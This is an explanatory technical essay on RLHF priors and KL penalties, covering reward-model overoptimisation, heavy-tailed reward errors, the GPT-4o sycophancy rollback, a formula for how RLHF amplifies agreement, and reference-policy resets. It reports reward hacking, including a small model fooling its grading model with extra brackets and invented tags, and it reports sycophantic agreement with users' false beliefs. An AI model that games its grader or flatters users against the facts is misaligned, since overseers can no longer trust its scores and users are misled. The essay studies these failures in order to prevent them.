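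More labels don't remove a structural assumption either. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits a trained policy's expected shortfall into a part due to misspecification and parts that shrink as labels accumulate. The paper's method uses a second, more flexible preference model to make the estimated reward less noisy. On Anthropic's HH data, its responses won 77% to 81% of comparisons against those of standard methods. But the method reduces only the parts that shrink with more labels. The part due to misspecification is the same as for standard RLHF and doesn't change with more feedback, much as Berk's theorem implies for Bayesian systems.

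The amount of feedback needed therefore depends first on how the assumption enters the system.

| How the assumption enters | What it takes to overturn it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| As a weight on a possibility | A finite number of informative comparisons | Odds of 99 to 1, with 70/30 choices: about 14 |
| As an exclusion | No number of comparisons; the designers have to change the model | A reward function with no feature for sources |
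| Through a fixed KL penalty | Strong enough agreement among people, rather than a number of labels | A reference gap of 20 nats at $\beta = 0.1$: more than 88% agreement |

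## Choosing how strongly to hold the prior

A prior that feedback can easily overturn gives little protection when the feedback is wrong, which is the main argument for a strong prior. In RLHF, for example, the KL penalty keeps the assistant close to the kind of text that people compared, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

### How far to optimise a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimisation comes to exploit a reward model's errors. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. Smaller reward models learned from up to 90,000 of its labels, and Gao and colleagues optimised a language model against each one. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the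 starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. By the first formula, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

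In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. For a policy that had moved a given distance from its starting point, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty's strength, β. They warned that this result might depend on their settings, and later experiments found a larger benefit from the penalty.

More comparisons make the reward model more accurate, so developers should be able to loosen the penalty as they collect them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out by how much. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence the developers allow, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ a measure of how well comparisons generalise across prompts. The gain in true reward is at most about

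$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Moving further than $\log(pM)$ nats therefore adds risk without raising this limit. A thousand times as many comparisons justify only 6.9 more nats. If rewards under the reference policy are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL-regularised optimum has a divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, which equals $\log(pM)$ when β is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\log(pM)}$. With $\sigma = p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million lowers β only from 0.27 to 0.19.

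Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted. They used labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so the exact budget may not carry over to human feedback.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

How useful the penalty is also depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as true utility plus an error. It compares light-tailed errors, where extreme values are exponentially rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are more common.

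Suppose that, under the reference policy, the probability of an error larger than $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A policy that raised the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% would increase its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the reference. If it instead raised the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000, it would gain at least as much with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Nearly all of its responses would be the same as before, so people would be no better off. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the first change would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

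The proven result for light-tailed errors is much more encouraging. If the error is independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β approaches zero, so a weaker prior is better in this case.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models scored unusually highly. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Their theorem shows that catastrophic policies exist, but not that training finds them, and capping the reward rules out such policies. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that some stricter penalties, such as one based on the chi-squared divergence,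 also prevent runaway reward for a broad class of heavy tails.

Light tails don't make it safe to drop the penalty, though, because the independence assumption probably fails. Gao and colleagues show that simple noise unrelated to quality would slow the growth of the gold score but never reverse it. The score did fall, so the errors must have been of a different kind, or related to quality. An assistant that pads its answers instead of finding sources makes an error related to quality.

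### User ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o let user feedback prevail where it should have been overridden, and the model became markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

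OpenAI had to weigh feedback against judgment a second time. The new version did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and launched the update. It started to withdraw the update four days after the rollout began, and later described the launch as the wrong call.

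The primary signal probably included human preferences too, so this wasn't purely a conflict between a prior and feedback. But OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and more ratings with the same bias would only have strengthened the case for launching. OpenAI now says it will block launches over such problems even when user tests look good. In effect, it now holds one prior strongly enough that average user approval can't outweigh it.

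### How RLHF amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula for the RLHF optimum to work out when this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference policy agrees with it with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses, and $m_0$ the average over those that correct the user. After optimisation, the probability of agreeing, $p^*$, satisfies

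$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction, the optimal policy agrees 29% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1. When β is low, a small bias in the labels can therefore produce a large bias in the assistant's behavior.

Shapira and colleagues note that a reference policy confident of the right answer nearly eliminates the effect, but this is true only when optimisation is weak. At β = 0.1, the same reward difference raises the chance of agreeing from 0.1% to 13%.

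One study tested how often reward models favour agreement by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a correct one. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-$n$ sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Raising β for every prompt would limit the damage where agreement scores higher, but would also give up the improvement elsewhere.

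Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty of $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward for agreeing responses when the penalty is positive. In the example above, the penalty is 0.5, which returns the agreement rate to the reference policy's 20%. This holds the prior strongly on one behaviour and leaves the rest to feedback. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues for correcting the reward, since a policy with a tight KL limit is still optimising the wrong objective. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty in training. The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the optimiser may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

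### Lowering or dropping β

The opposite mistake is to hold a wrong prior too strongly, and lowering β is the most direct remedy. Many developers now drop the KL penalty entirely, but mostly for tasks with checkable answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows why dropping it may not work as well when training on human preferences. The table gives the paper's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first two rows show accuracy on school maths problems, and the third shows how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

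| Source of the reward | Before RL | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that checks the answer | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| A language model that marks the answer | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| A reward model trained on comparisons | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |

With the rule, the penalty made almost no difference, and for a smaller model it lowered accuracy from 52% to 44%. When a language model did the marking, accuracy collapsed without the penalty. In a similar run, the smaller model fooled its marker with extra brackets and invented tags, even though the marker was given the correct answer. With the reward model, the penalty added about six points even though Ackermann and colleagues also stopped each run early, so in their tests it provided a benefit that early stopping alone did not. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the comparisons and judged the answers, so even the reward-model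 result doesn't measure human preferences directly.

Other results on checkable tasks are mixed. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing the penalty made little difference. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty tied the model to the base model's mix of answers. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) continued training a maths model from its best checkpoint. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed a fall in its scores on new problems, while β = 1 prevented the fall but also stopped the model from improving.

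The same β can also have different effects in different software. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) analysed several ways of estimating the penalty from samples in *A Comedy of Estimators*. In one of them, the penalty's average gradient is zero, so β adds noise to training without pulling the model towards the reference policy. Developers should therefore measure how far the policy moves before concluding that β is too high or too low.

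### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the log-ratio after $i$ rounds is

$$\log\frac{\pi_i(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_i(y_2\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} + i\,\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

Ackermann and colleagues point out that running $i$ rounds this way is the same as running a single round at β/$i$. If 60% of people prefer a response, each round at β = 0.1 adds about 4 nats in its favour, and five rounds overcome a reference gap of 20 nats. The extra rounds collect no new votes, so the same comparisons, and any errors in them, are counted five times.

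In practice, resetting the reference has a different effect from lowering β, because training rarely reaches the optimum. On a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues found that no fixed β matched resets for a one-billion-parameter model. Its win rate was 78% with resets and 62% without, as judged by a reward model rather than people. Resets also helped two of the other three models. On general instructions, resets did about as well as a fixed reference for two models and worse for a third (49% with resets, 53% without).

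Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to reset the reference. With a fixed reference, the penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the highest possible reward. But they construct a case in which the base model has at least a one-in-six chance of giving the best response, and training with a weak penalty makes that response extremely rare at first, even while the average reward rises. Recovering it then takes exponentially many steps. Resets allow a strong penalty in each round, which prevents this, and the policy can still reach the best response over many rounds. The theory assumes the reward is correct, so it doesn't cover the risk of repeatedly amplifying a reward model's mistakes.

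NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used resets to keep a small model improving on mathematics, code, puzzles and other automatically checked tasks. It set β to a tiny value, 0.0001, and reset when scores fell or stopped rising. Several resets coincided with other changes to training, so the results don't isolate the effect of the resets.

For human preferences, collecting new comparisons with each reset would be safer, since the old ones describe text the model no longer writes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of feedback and found that over-optimisation diminished as the reward model improved, though the gains levelled off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, but it left less room for the policy to change.

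### Which remedy fits which cause

Developers can also change the starting point, the feedback or the hypothesis space.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lower or drop β | How much the reward counts against the reference policy | It amplifies the reward model's errors |
| Reset the reference policy | The point from which the penalty measures movement | It counts the same errors again in each round |
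| Choose another base model | Every inherited leaning at once | The new model has leanings nobody has measured |
| Correct the SFT data | What the reference policy tends to write | Designers swap one assumption of theirs for another |
| Compare answers that differ on the disputed value | What the feedback covers | Raters may share a bias about that value |
| Add hypotheses | What the system is able to conclude | Learning takes more labels, and the prior matters more until they arrive |

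If the prior gives the right answer too little weight, developers should weaken it. For a written prior, that means widening it or lowering the odds, unless the odds came from good data. For a KL penalty, it means lowering β or using resets, but only after comparisons confirm that people prefer the new responses. Removing the reference policy's influence altogether goes too far, because preference matching still needs it to screen out gibberish, and weakening the reference term in DPO eventually made responses worse.

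Fixing an **exclusion** requires new hypotheses, and a lower β would make matters worse. The length-only reward model from earlier gives longer answers an extra reward of 0.85, but users want sources. With an even reference policy, the assistant would write long answers 70% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1. A low inferred κ is one sign that a feature is missing. After adding the feature, the designers should ask for comparisons that separate it from those already in the model.

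When the problem is the starting point, the remedy depends on the labels. If they favor responses that go against the model's leaning, and the model already produces those responses fairly often, lowering β should be enough. If the labels contain no information about the disputed value, lowering β can't add it. Developers then need comparisons in which the two answers take different sides on that value, like the pairs that moved Llama's stances by more than 40 percentage points in the DPO experiments.

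If the model almost never produces the response people want, few comparisons will include it, and the KL penalty will discourage the model from producing it more often. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* describes how this can happen when developers compress a large model into a small one before preference training. The small model keeps common behaviours and loses rare ones. In tests with the SmolLM2 family, preference training did not reliably restore the wanted behaviour. Training the large model on preferences first and then compressing it worked better. Where no suitable larger model exists, developers can add examples of the missing behaviour to the SFT data, so that the reference policy produces it often enough for people to judge.
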